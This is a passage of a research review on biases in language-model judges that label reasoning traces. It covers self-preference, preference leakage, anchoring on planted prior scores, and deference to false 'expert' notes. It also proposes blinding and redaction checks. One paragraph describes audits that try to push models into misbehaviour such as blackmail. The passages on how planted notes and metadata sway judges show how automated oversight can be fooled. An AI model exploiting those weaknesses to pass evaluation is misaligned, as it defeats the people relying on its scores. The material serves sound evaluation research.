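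Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) left out model names in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, so that no model's reputation could affect the scores. Ten models repeatedly chose 20 elements for a story from a list of 200 prepared sentences. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. When the prompt called a selection "your own", the average score was 0.43 points higher than when it called the same selection the work of "another language model". Whether the claim was true made no difference, and all ten judges shifted in the same direction.

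Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised novelty scores by 0.24 points but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

Many judge prompts introduce the text as the work of another model. In the story task, eight of the ten judges gave lower scores with such a phrase than with no label. Comparisons between models should still be valid if every trace gets the same phrase.

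### What a judge infers from style

Without labels, Chae and colleagues found no sign that judges favour their own selections. Most judges did give their own selections higher raw scores, but largely because the better selectors got higher scores from all the judges. The difference was 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06) after adjusting for selection quality and judge strictness and leaving out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. They also cite Roytburg and colleagues, who attribute about 90% of the self-preference in earlier measurements to judges' difficulty with hard questions, so older figures for self-preference are probably too high.

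But Popov's 90 texts, unlike a selection of prepared sentences, contain the author's own prose, and the judges' scores depended on which model had written the text. Under a neutral file name, GPT-6.1 Sol scored texts from its own family 0.34 points higher than its general strictness and the texts' general quality would predict. Gemini 4 Argon scored its family's texts 0.55 points higher, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its family's 0.28 points lower.

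The two studies agree if judges respond to style. A model may write and grade by the same standard, which would look like favouritism even if it couldn't identify the author. Sonnet is an exception whether or not recognition is involved.

Judges also seem to favour stronger models. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave judges a mathematics problem and two worked solutions, and asked which, if any, were correct. When exactly one solution was right, Llama 3.1 70B sometimes approached 100% accuracy as a judge if that solution came from the model that was better at the task overall, but the judges' accuracy was often below 20% if it came from the weaker model. Simple features of the writing, such as sequences of parts of speech, predicted 70% to 75% of the verdicts.

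Stephan and colleagues suggest that better models mislead the judges by writing more convincingly. That is plausible, but the problems that a strong model gets wrong and a weak one gets right are unusual. Many of them may lead the judge into the same mistake as the strong model, and it would then prefer the wrong solution whatever its style. The judges in this analysis were open models from 2024, and current ones can solve most such problems. A judge that can't, like the small ones that Gjølbye and colleagues used, is still at risk of preferring the wrong solution.

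### Kinship between the judge and the author

Many models learn from text that other models wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours a "student" model trained on the judge's own answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. These three teacher models then judged the students in pairs.

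To measure the bias, take one student. Let w be the share of comparisons that its own teacher awards to it, v the share that the other student's teacher awards to it, and m the average of w and v. The teacher's bias is

(w − m) / m

and the leakage score is the average of this value for the two teachers. If two students are equally good and each teacher prefers its own student 60% of the time, then w is 60%, v is 40% and the score is 20%.

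The score was 23.6% for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, and lower when the judge was more distantly related to the teacher.

| Relation between the judge and the teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| They are the same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| They are close relatives, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| They share a family but not a series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

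A judge isn't always biased towards a related model. For the students of GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero with both small models, perhaps because those two teachers rate similar answers highly. The bias also depends on how the student learns. The score was 5.2% when the student learned from the teachers' preferences between answers, and there was no bias towards the teacher when the student only saw a few of their answers as examples in its prompt.

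Distilled reasoning models belong to the worst case, because they learn directly from another model's traces. Gjølbye and colleagues' study included four models that learned from DeepSeek-R1, and a judge from DeepSeek would be closely related to them. The researchers didn't use a DeepSeek judge, but two of their judges were also among the models they studied.

The judges in *Preference Leakage* recognised answers from their own student models with only 30% to 53% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. They favoured those students anyway. The answers did contain clear signs of their origin, because a small classifier trained to tell three students apart identified the right one 82.4% of the time. Asking a judge to guess which model wrote a trace is therefore a poor test of whether authorship affects its labels.

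### From preferences to behaviour labels

These experiments measured which text a judge prefers, how highly it scores a text, or whether it accepts an answer. None tested whether a judge finds more self-correction in a trace when it is told which model wrote it. The results apply to that question only if several assumptions hold.

Knowing which model wrote a trace is more likely to bias a label that leaves room for interpretation. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, an irrelevant cue changed 30% of the verdicts that a typed decision model gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. In *Preference Leakage*, bias was smallest on mathematical questions and larger on writing and programming. Labeling plainly worded self-corrections should therefore be less prone to this bias than applying a label such as "overthinking".

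To affect a label, the model's name also has to suggest something about the behaviour being labelled. A good reputation might lead a judge to expect more verification and sounder logic but fewer corrections, since a strong model makes fewer mistakes. The tag "reasoning" might lead it to expect more corrections. So even if a name raises quality scores, that doesn't show whether the judge would label a given behaviour more or less often.

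Finally, the effect has to differ between the models being compared. Popov's results for single texts suggest that it could raise some labels and lower others equally within each model's traces, in which case most of it would become noise.

Suppose a fifth of the traces are ambiguous, and the tag "reasoning" leads the judge to find self-correction in an extra quarter of those. The measured rate of self-correction would then rise by 5 percentage points. That could easily explain a gap of 3 or 4 points, but not the 18-point gap on LogiQA2 in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*.

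### Giving the judge the useful facts without the name

The best reason to tell the judge which model wrote the trace is that some providers release only a summary of the model's reasoning. A summary may describe the approach that worked and omit two that failed, so a judge would find less strategy shifting than there was. A judge given the model's name may treat the text as a summary instead of labeling a gap as a skipped step.

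The researcher can tell the judge "This text is a summary of longer reasoning" without naming the model. If only one model in the study has summaries, this sentence still singles out that model's traces, although it reveals less about the model's reputation than a name would. It is safer to give every trace the same note, such as "The text may be complete or a summary. Label only behaviours that appear in it." Because no note can restore the text a summary leaves out, the researcher should record which traces are summaries and avoid comparing their behaviour rates with those of complete traces, even if the judge can't tell which model wrote them.

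Another reason to name the model is that some models write "wait" every few lines without changing anything, and a judge told about this habit could discount the word. A label's definition can do the same for all models, as it does in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*.

The trace may still contain the model's name, because models sometimes refer to themselves. A program can replace known model and company names with a placeholder such as "[model]" and remove the markers that some models put around their reasoning. Someone should check the replacements, because the program could also replace words that don't refer to a model, such as "Gemini" in a problem about the zodiac.

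### Unrelated judges and mixed panels

Choosing a judge from a family with no model in the study is usually the simplest way to prevent it from favouring its own traces. The judge could still be related to a studied model through training data, which is hard to rule out because developers rarely disclose which models' output they trained on. Unrelated judges can also share biases. Saraf and colleagues found that Claude's name tended to raise scores and Gemini's tended to lower them with all three judges, so changing the judge may achieve little if the prompt contains names.

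If a study covers every major family, a panel with one judge from each is an alternative. In Popov's estimates, texts from Gemini's own family gain 0.55 points when Gemini is the only judge. Averaging all three judges would leave each family's texts with a third of their own judge's bias, or +0.18 for Gemini, +0.11 for GPT and −0.09 for Claude. The largest distortion between two families would then be about 0.28 points, half as much as with Gemini alone.

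Excluding each judge from labelling its own family's traces would remove the rest of this bias, but different pairs of judges would then label different models. If one judge is stricter than the others, the models it doesn't label would seem to differ from the rest only because that judge was excluded. To correct for this, the researcher would have to estimate each judge's strictness from traces that all of them had labelled.

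A panel can also reduce the effect of a model name accidentally included in the prompt, provided the judges don't all react to it on the same traces. In Lukassen and colleagues' test with model names, when one 2026 language model changed its verdict, another changed its own on the same prompt 13% of the time, compared with 7% when the first had not changed. This overlap is weak, so a majority vote should overrule many of these changes. The overlap was stronger across all the cues they tested (30% against 10%) and stronger still for emotional language, so a panel may not protect equally well against every kind of information.

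### Rewriting the trace

A researcher can also have another model rewrite every trace in a neutral style. In one test in *Preference Leakage*, the small model Qwen3 8B rewrote the student models' answers to remove one kind of feature at a time, which reduced the bias.

| Students of | Original | Style removed | Formatting removed | Wording changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 17.5% | 9.0% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
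| Llama and Gemini | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 2.4% |

A second test used pairs of answers, one of them by a student of GPT-4, for which people had already chosen the better answer. The test measured bias as how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose its student than wrongly rejected it. Paraphrasing the answers didn't reduce this bias (17.8 points before, 18.7 after), and neither did a prompt meant to reduce it (18.3).

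Rewriting can also remove the behaviours the judge is supposed to label. In the train example, a model asked for neutral prose could easily merge sentences 2 to 4 into "Adding 95 minutes to 14:40 gives 16:15", which is correct but omits the self-correction. Expressions of doubt and repeated checks are just as easily lost, because they look like clutter to an editor. Some models' traces may also lose more than others. If one model corrects itself in long, hesitant passages and another in a single plain sentence, the first will probably lose more corrections, and the rewriting will create a difference between them.

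The rewriting model also adds its own style, which may suit some judges better than others. Chae and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite all the research proposals, and Claude Opus 4.7 was one of the judges. Using the same model to rewrite every proposal was fair to the authors in that respect, but the resulting style may have been more familiar to Opus than to the other judges.

Removing only the formatting is a better compromise. In the first test it reduced the bias about as much as removing the style did. A program can delete headings, bold type, bullet marks and emoji and standardise the line breaks without changing a word, so nearly all the evidence for the behaviours remains. The program might reduce the bias less than Qwen3 8B did, and plain traces have little formatting to remove. Anyone who still wants a full rewrite should first have a person mark the behaviours in a sample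 of traces from each model, before and after rewriting, and count how many are lost.

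## Showing or hiding difficulty, earlier scores and measurements of the trace

A judge told that a problem is hard may expect doubt and changes of strategy, which can decide the label of any sentence that fits more than one definition. "Wait, let me check" fits two, because "wait" suggests doubt and "check" suggests verification. Gjølbye and colleagues give almost the same words as an example of uncertainty monitoring, and "Let me verify by plugging in" as an example of verification. A keyword rule applied in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) would label the sentence self-verification, because it counts every "check" and "verify" that way. The definitions in *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) depend on what the sentence does. Evaluating a specific claim is verification and regulating the reasoning process is monitoring, so "Wait, let me check" is probably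 monitoring and the calculation after it is verification.

Suppose a trace has four sentences of plain doubt, four of plain verification and four like "Wait, let me check", which could be either. A judge told that the problem is easy labels two of the ambiguous sentences as doubt and two as verification, for a total of six each. A judge told that it is hard labels three as doubt and one as verification, for a total of seven doubt and five verification. The second judge's doubt count is a sixth higher and its verification count a sixth lower, although the text is the same. When every sentence gets exactly one label, overcounting one behaviour means undercounting another.

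If Gjølbye and colleagues' judges had seen the problem difficulty, such a bias could have widened the gap in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B between the shares for uncertainty monitoring (98%) and verification (−24%).

A clearer definition leaves less room for bias in the judge's labels. For example, it could count a sentence as verification only if that sentence or the next one carries out a check. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) instead puts doubt and checking into one category, "reflection". This removes the ambiguity between them, but a study that uses this category can't compare the two.

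No published experiment seems to compare judges' labels for the same traces with and without a difficulty rating. The nearest evidence comes from judges that saw an earlier score or an earlier reviewer's conclusion. Those are stronger hints because they concern what the judge has to decide, so a difficulty rating probably has a smaller effect.

### Earlier scores in the prompt

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers of moderate to good quality. One prompt had no metadata, another identified the text as a revision, and a third added an attempt number and a "prior score". This score was random and always below 4, so it carried no information about the text.

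Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with the full block of metadata than with none. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 1.14) and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. The metadata affected code reviews much less than the other kinds of text.

The prior score may not have caused all of this, since the block also contained the attempt number. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave a 93% probability to a score of 5 without the block and almost zero with it, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. But on a summary, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point of prior score.

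The experiment closest to behaviour labelling used 441 commercial messages that people had sorted into three compliance categories. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these errors when it was given no earlier label, but only 11% when it was shown the classifier's wrong label. For the other 219 messages, the researchers supplied a wrong label, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. Of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly without an earlier label, it changed 17 to the wrong label it was shown.

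Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies with GPT-4.1. The first, a warning to disregard the metadata, worked on the messages, where accuracy was 74% with and without the wrong label (95% confidence interval for the change −5 to +5 percentage points). It failed on the one summary they used to test scores, where the score dropped by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. The second, asking the judge to reason step by step, increased the drop to 0.63 points and had no clear benefit on the messages.

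A judge's earlier answers can also influence its later ones within a single reply. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, the judge labels behaviours and then, in the same reply, gives a complexity score from 1 to 5 and an efficiency rating. Neither score can influence the behaviour labels, because both come after them, but the labels can influence the complexity score. A researcher who used that score to measure difficulty and compared it with the labels would partly be correlating the labels with themselves.

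### Notes that assert a conclusion

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges resist a false hint when they can check the facts themselves. The judges assessed whether an AI agent had completed a task. Depending on the task, they could run code, query databases and inspect files, or search the web. Each judge assessed every case three times without a hint, then three more times with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite of the judge's majority verdict.

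Across five sets of tasks, the note overturned 11% of the correct verdicts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24% of those by Qwen3-235B, 28% of those by GPT-OSS-120B and 38% of those by Claude Opus 4.7. Opus was the most accurate of the four without the note, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed this weakness. In 67% to 75% of the cases where the two Claude judges reversed a correct verdict, the judge gathered the evidence and stated the right conclusion, then deferred to the expert. Even a remark by someone who admitted to having "only skimmed" the work overturned 8% of correct verdicts.

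A second experiment resembles behaviour labelling more closely. Sonnet read records of failed attempts and marked each of seven or nine kinds of error as present or absent. Brown and colleagues then added a note about these errors and measured what share of the categories marked absent Sonnet changed to present. If Sonnet had marked five absent and changed three of them after the note, the effect was 60%.

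The wording of the note made a large difference. The effect was 80% for a note that the record had been "pre-tagged by a domain expert" as showing the errors, compared with 54% when the source was an automated checker and 38% when it was an earlier language-model judge. With the automated checker as the source, the effect was 62% for "definitely" and 22% for "possibly". When the note was only a request to check for the errors, the effect was 22% to 24%. These categories had no answer key, so some of the added marks may have been right.

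These results suggest that showing the judge an earlier behaviour label is riskier than showing it a difficulty rating. A judge that sees "self-correction detected" is told that the behaviour is present, while one that sees "difficulty: 5 of 5" has to infer what a hard problem implies. Even a small effect of the rating on the judge's labels would still distort a later comparison of those labels with difficulty.

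Brown and colleagues also tested four remedies on Sonnet. The note always contradicted the judge, so it also corrected some wrong verdicts, and the remedies reduced these corrections too.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One line telling the judge not to defer to any stated verdict | 5% | 12% |
| A checklist that requires evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
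| Guidance distilled from the judge's earlier runs | 8% | 13% |
| A second pass that audits verdicts of failure | 16% | 29% |

The one-line instruction worked best, but its author knew what kind of hint the judge would see. Someone who doesn't know which field is causing the problem would probably write a less effective instruction. Losing the corrections matters less for behaviour labels, because a leftover field does not systematically contradict the judge's mistakes. Also, only about a third of the corrections came from a better investigation.

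Newer and larger models may be less influenced by earlier labels. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models borderline refund, warranty and claim requests, each with three similar past cases. Changing the recorded decisions on those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 39 points. One instruction reduced this effect to 22 points, and another reduced it to 29. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no detectable tendency to follow the recorded decisions.

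With the decisions removed, the facts of the past cases still influenced both models, but in the opposite direction. The models' approval rates were 19 to 41 points lower when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial. A borderline request apparently looked weak beside strong ones. Example traces in a judge's prompt might have a similar effect, making a moderately hesitant trace seem confident beside a very hesitant one. The researcher should therefore use the same examples for every trace, rather than choosing them to match each trace's difficulty.

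### What a judge can tell about difficulty without a rating

A supplied difficulty rating can be wrong for the model under study. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators labelled 406 questions on Indian financial regulation as easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps each question needed. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of twelve models. A judge told that a question was hard would often expect the model to struggle when it had no reason to.

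A judge that isn't shown the difficulty rating still has some information about difficulty, especially if it sees the question. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on the hidden states of 60 models to predict human difficulty ratings, and reached a correlation of about 0.88 on problems from a mathematics competition. But a model doesn't necessarily use this information. When Gjølbye and colleagues removed nearly all the difficulty information that a linear probe could find in one model's hidden states, the correlation between difficulty and corrected directness stayed the same.

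A judge's own impression of difficulty may also be inaccurate. In *QuantumBench* (2025), a GPT-5 model rated quantum science questions as harder than human experts did. The paper suggests that long descriptions and many equations may have made elementary problems look difficult.

Traces also contain clues to difficulty. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that some begin with remarks such as "This looks like a simple problem". A program can mask these remarks, but if the study is about how models assess their own task, they may be part of the behaviour being studied.

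A judge's errors can depend on a problem's difficulty even if the judge doesn't know how hard the problem is. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), models marked answers from a bioinformatics course less accurately as the exercises got harder, and most were more generous than the human graders on difficult questions. In *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025), however, judges scored answers to hard exam questions more accurately than answers to easy ones. Researchers therefore can't assume which way difficulty will affect a judge's accuracy, and should compare its labels with a person's separately for easy and hard problems.

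### Length and internal measurements

Researchers usually want the labels to help explain length, token counts and measurements of hidden states. Showing these values to the judge makes the analysis circular, as showing it directness would have done in Gjølbye and colleagues' study. There is also no good reason to show the judge hidden-state measurements, because ordinary definitions of behaviours don't mention hidden states.

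Length is harder to hide because the judge reads the text. It is also an unreliable clue to difficulty, so a judge that treats every long trace as a sign of a hard problem will often be wrong. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) compared two models and found that, among easy questions, each model wrote more on those the other found harder. Among hard questions, those hard for both models sometimes got shorter answers.

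Showing the judge one sentence at a time would conceal the length. In the train example, sentence 5 begins "To check", so the judge could recognise it as verification without context. But sentence 4, "Seventy-five minutes after 15:00 is 16:15", looks like ordinary arithmetic unless the judge has read sentence 3, which rejects 15:75. A judge that saw only isolated sentences would therefore miss part of the self-correction.

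*Routes of Reasoning* has its judge, GPT-5.5, label one segment at a time but also gives it the full trace. The judge needs the full trace for some labels, such as "restatement", which includes repeating a fact established earlier. *Capable yet Parsimonious* uses a program to cut the trace at blank lines and sentence endings, and the judge then labels each unit in its local context. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives the judge the whole reasoning chain and lets it decide where each labelled part begins and ends, so the judge also influences the number of parts.

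For most behaviours, a fixed window is a reasonable compromise. The judge could label one sentence and see the five before it and the two after it, without learning how long the trace is. The window would still fail when a sentence corrects something written hundreds of sentences earlier. Labelling a few dozen traces with both the window and the full trace would show how often this happens.

The judge's errors also accumulate with length. If a behaviour never occurs but the judge wrongly marks 1% of sentences, independently of one another, about 40% of 50-sentence traces and 99% of 500-sentence traces will contain at least one mark. Labelling whole traces would then make the behaviour look much more common in long traces, although the rate per sentence is 1% in both. Researchers should therefore divide the number of marks by the number of sentences or words. The keyword rule in *Which Reasoning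 Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* similarly adjusts for total words.

A researcher can also adjust for trace length in the analysis, for example by adding its logarithm to a regression. But the behaviours themselves make traces longer. If each check adds five sentences, holding length fixed compares a trace full of checks with one that is equally long for some other reason. The adjusted figure therefore shows what fills traces of a given length, not how much more the model checks on hard problems. Both results are useful, so the unadjusted figure should appear beside the adjusted one.

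Comparing parts of the same trace avoids much of the problem. Gjølbye and colleagues divided traces into 100-token windows and compared the directness of windows with many strategy changes to that of windows with few. Directness differed significantly in five of seven models, but the effects were small. Most of the association between strategy changes and directness therefore came from differences between problems, where length and difficulty are hardest to separate.

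### Overthinking and other labels defined by difficulty

The case for showing difficulty is strongest when the definition of a behaviour refers to it. If overthinking means putting in more effort than a problem needs, a judge can't apply the label without some idea of how much effort the problem needs. Thirty checks may be sensible for a hard proof but excessive for 2 + 2.

Published studies have mostly avoided asking a judge to make this comparison. *THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (2025) calculates overthinking from token counts. For each question, it takes the average length of a model's reasoning and subtracts the length of the shortest chain that led any of the tested models to a correct answer:

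overthinking = mean over questions of (average length − shortest correct length)

This measure is easy to reproduce, but one lucky guess can set the shortest length too low. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines difficulty separately for each model, as the fewest reasoning steps after which that model can give the correct answer. Any later steps are redundant or harmful. Neither measure gives a value for a problem that nobody solves, and both depend on correctness, so a correlation with accuracy needs careful interpretation.

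*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) controls difficulty through its choice of questions. Its overthinking test uses deliberately simple questions, and its judge checks the answer without seeing the reasoning.

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) used a judge to score overthinking in agents that fix software problems. They defined overthinking as relying on internal reasoning instead of getting feedback from the environment, without reference to difficulty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each record from 0 to 10 for excessive planning, taking several actions without waiting for results, and finishing without checking. The prompt did not include a difficulty rating or say whether the fix had succeeded.

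| Study | What counts as overthinking | What the judge does | How difficulty enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *THOUGHTTERMINATOR* | Tokens beyond the shortest correct chain | Not needed for the measure | Through the shortest chain |
| *Thinking Past the Answer* | Steps after the model could already answer correctly | Not needed for the measure | Through the steps each model needs |
| *OptimalThinkingBench* | Long reasoning on simple questions | Checks the answer | Through the choice of questions |
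| Cuadron and colleagues | Internal reasoning in place of feedback | Scores the whole record | It doesn't |

The overthinking scores in Cuadron and colleagues' study don't simply measure length. The model o1 scored higher at low reasoning effort than at high effort (2.77 against 2.43), although it uses fewer reasoning tokens at low effort. Difficulty can't explain their most practical result either, because it comes from comparing attempts at the same problem. When o1 made two low-effort attempts at each problem and the researchers kept the one with the lower overthinking score, the share of problems solved rose from 21.0% to 27.3%. The judge could still have picked up obvious signs of failure, such as error messages in the record or the model finishing without checking its work.

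Cuadron and colleagues kept the word "overthinking" out of the instructions so that the judge wouldn't apply its own definition. But the reply format they printed includes "overthinking_score", so the judge saw the word anyway. This could matter. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Li (2026) swapped the label definitions in three codebooks for political texts and found that models rarely treated the new definitions as authoritative. A neutral name such as "score_A" is safer.

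For most studies, it is better to have a blind judge label the raw behaviour and to add difficulty in the analysis. Suppose traces contain an average of two checks at the easiest level and eight at the hardest, and the judge counts eight checks in one trace from each level. The researcher subtracts the averages and gets an excess of six checks for the easy problem and none for the hard one. If someone later improves the difficulty ratings, the researcher can recalculate the excess without running the judge again.

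A judge shown the difficulty rating would combine it with the number of checks and its own idea of how much checking is normal into one label, and nobody could separate them afterwards. The label would also tend to fall as difficulty rises, because eight checks are excessive on an easy problem but normal on a hard one. A finding that models overthink easy problems would then partly restate the definition of overthinking.

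Counts can't always show that a method is excessive. A model might use a long algebraic method where one line of arithmetic would do, and a judge needs to know what the problem requires to recognise that. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) notes that extra context can raise a judge's overall accuracy while introducing new biases, but the gain may be worth the risk here. The researcher can run a separate pass for this label, giving the judge a difficulty estimate measured for the model under study instead of a benchmark's tag. A short worked solution would help the judge more than a rating, but it would also reveal the reference answer. In either case, the researcher shouldn't use the label as evidence of how behaviour changes with difficulty.

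## Testing whether a judge uses information it was shown

A saved prompt shows which fields a judge received, but the labels must be examined to find out whether those fields affected them. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) describes two ways to check this. It studies audits in which one model tries to get another to misbehave, for example by attempting blackmail, and a judge scores the conversations. The prompts include the name of the behaviour, an identifier for the scenario and the auditor's instructions. A judge could therefore give a high score because the conversation is about blackmail, even if the audited model never attempted any.

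The first check removes this information from a sample of conversations, or replaces it with neutral placeholders, and has the judge score them again. The second keeps the information but removes the audited model's replies, so the judge should give the lowest possible score. Jao and Lampinen list both as conditions for trusting the scores, but they report no results from either and don't specify how much disagreement is too much.

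Both checks also work for reasoning traces, and two more tests cover what they miss. The costs below are for a sample of 600 traces that a judge has already labelled after being shown the information.

| Test | What the judge receives | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata-only check | The metadata, without the trace | 20 to 200 |
| Guess-the-field test | The trace without the field, and a request to guess it | 600 short ones |
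| Redaction check | The trace without the field | 600, plus reruns |
| Swapped-label test | The trace with a false value in the field | 600, plus reruns and the work of inventing believable values |

### Metadata-only check

The judge gets the full template with the metadata filled in and the trace slot left empty. With two correctness flags, five difficulty levels and two model names, 20 prompts cover every combination.

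A judge given an empty trace should return only negative labels, because the trace contains no behaviours. If it reports verification when the prompt marks the answer as correct but not when the prompt marks it as incorrect, it is inferring the behaviour from the correctness flag. If it reports verification in both cases, the template probably has a fault, such as an example that the judge mistook for the trace.

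Research on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, has long used a similar check, which tests a model on the second sentence alone. The dataset passes if the model does poorly. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed that a dataset can pass and still contain shortcuts that appear only when both sentences are present. A model given the second sentence and trivial patterns from the first solved 15% of the examples that had counted as hard. A judge can pass this kind of test too, because a flag on its own gives it nothing to label, even if the same flag may decide the label when shown beside "let me make sure".

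A judge that fails the test may still use the information it was shown. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) argues that a high score on part of the input shows only that a model could ignore the rest. It found that models often made good use of the rest.

Filling the trace slot with a borderline sentence, instead of leaving it empty, improves the test. Running twenty such sentences under both flags takes only 40 calls and covers the cases in which a flag is most likely to matter.

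### Guess-the-field test

Withholding a field achieves little if the judge can infer it anyway. You can test this by giving the judge each trace exactly as the labelling prompt presents it and asking it to guess the field's value. This has to be a separate call so that the guess can't influence the labels.

Fiedler's grading prompt is nearly ready to use for correctness. The judge reads a question and a model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed, and decides whether the reasoning implies the correct answer. Fiedler warns that the answer may still appear earlier in the text, but this is not a problem here as long as the labelling judge sees the same text.

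Raw accuracy is a poor score for these guesses, because a judge that calls almost everything right will do well on a sample of mostly right answers. Clinical researchers have the same difficulty when they ask patients which treatment they think they received. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare three ways of scoring the replies. The simplest, adapted to traces, is

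index = share of right traces guessed right − share of wrong traces guessed right

The index is 0 if the guesses carry no information and 1 if they are perfect. In one acupuncture trial it was only about 0.10, because nearly all the patients guessed that they had received real acupuncture, including all 42 who had and 19 of the 21 who had the sham version. The guesses of the first group alone would have suggested that blinding had failed completely. The figures of 0.54 and 0.29 for GPT-4o, from Tu and colleagues' data, are values of the same index.

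If the judge may answer "don't know", the Bang index is more suitable. For each group, it subtracts the number of wrong guesses from the number of correct ones and divides by the size of the group. This can reveal a judge that recognises failures but not successes.

Current judges will probably be good at identifying which lab's model wrote a text, but only for some labs. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, had models name the lab behind stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of those from eight other labs. They usually mistook texts by the Chinese model Kimi K3 for Claude's. Reasoning traces may be easier or harder to identify than these texts, but if they are about as hard, a judge comparing unlabelled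 traces from Kimi and Claude might treat them all as Claude's.

A high index shows only that the judge could use the field. Bias is still possible when the index is low, since the judges in *Preference Leakage* favoured related models they couldn't recognise.

### Redaction check

To test whether the judge uses the correctness flag, the researcher draws 300 correct and 300 incorrect traces at random and has the judge label each one twice, once with the flag and once without it. Replacing the flag with "[withheld]" is better than deleting the line, because deleting it also changes the prompt's layout. Kapetanovic and colleagues used their revision-only prompt for a similar reason, to separate the effect of announcing a revision from the effect of what they added to it.

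Suppose the labels for self-correction come out like this:

| | Right traces (300) | Wrong traces (300) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled without the flag | 114 (38%) | 114 (38%) |
| Label appears with the flag | 42 (14%) | 9 (3%) |
| Label disappears with the flag | 12 (4%) | 30 (10%) |
| Labelled with the flag | 144 (48%) | 93 (31%) |

The rate rises by 10 points on right traces and falls by 7 on wrong ones. The number that matters for a correlation with accuracy is the difference between these changes:

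D = (0.14 − 0.04) − (0.03 − 0.10) = 0.17

To find the standard error, score each trace +1 if the label appears, −1 if it disappears and 0 if nothing changes. The variance of these scores is the share that changed minus the square of the net change:

- right traces: 0.18 − 0.10² = 0.170
- wrong traces: 0.13 − 0.07² = 0.125

The standard error of D is then

√(0.170/300 + 0.125/300) ≈ 0.031

and the 95% interval is 0.17 ± 1.96 × 0.031, or roughly 11 to 23 points. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for a difference that large. In this sample, showing the flag raises Behavioral Lift from zero to about 18 points.

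Other summaries of the same data would hide the problem. The overall rate of self-correction rises only from 38% to 39.5%, and the two sets of labels agree on 84.5% of traces (κ = 0.67), which many researchers would find acceptable. Using different traces for the two conditions would raise the standard error from 3.1 to 5.6 points, and bringing it back to 3.1 would take about three times as many traces.

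Published redaction checks are rare, but two give results. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), judges scored models' responses in 3,600 trials, then scored them again with the reasoning trace hidden. About 6% of the labels changed, but the study's main effect only fell from 6.8 to 6.7 percentage points. The changes evidently didn't favour either side of the comparison.

*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) examines how models describe the intentions of animated triangles. The judges' prompt gave an expected score for each clip, taken from human averages, and the study then compared the models with those same averages. When the researchers noticed this, they removed the expected scores and had the same judges rate the same responses again. On the clips that suggest mental states, the mean score for intention fell from 2.46 to 2.31 in the main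 version of the task. The median stayed at 2.0, so comparing medians would have missed the change. The models still resembled the same human groups. The paper uses the blinded scores throughout and includes the original ones in an appendix for comparison.

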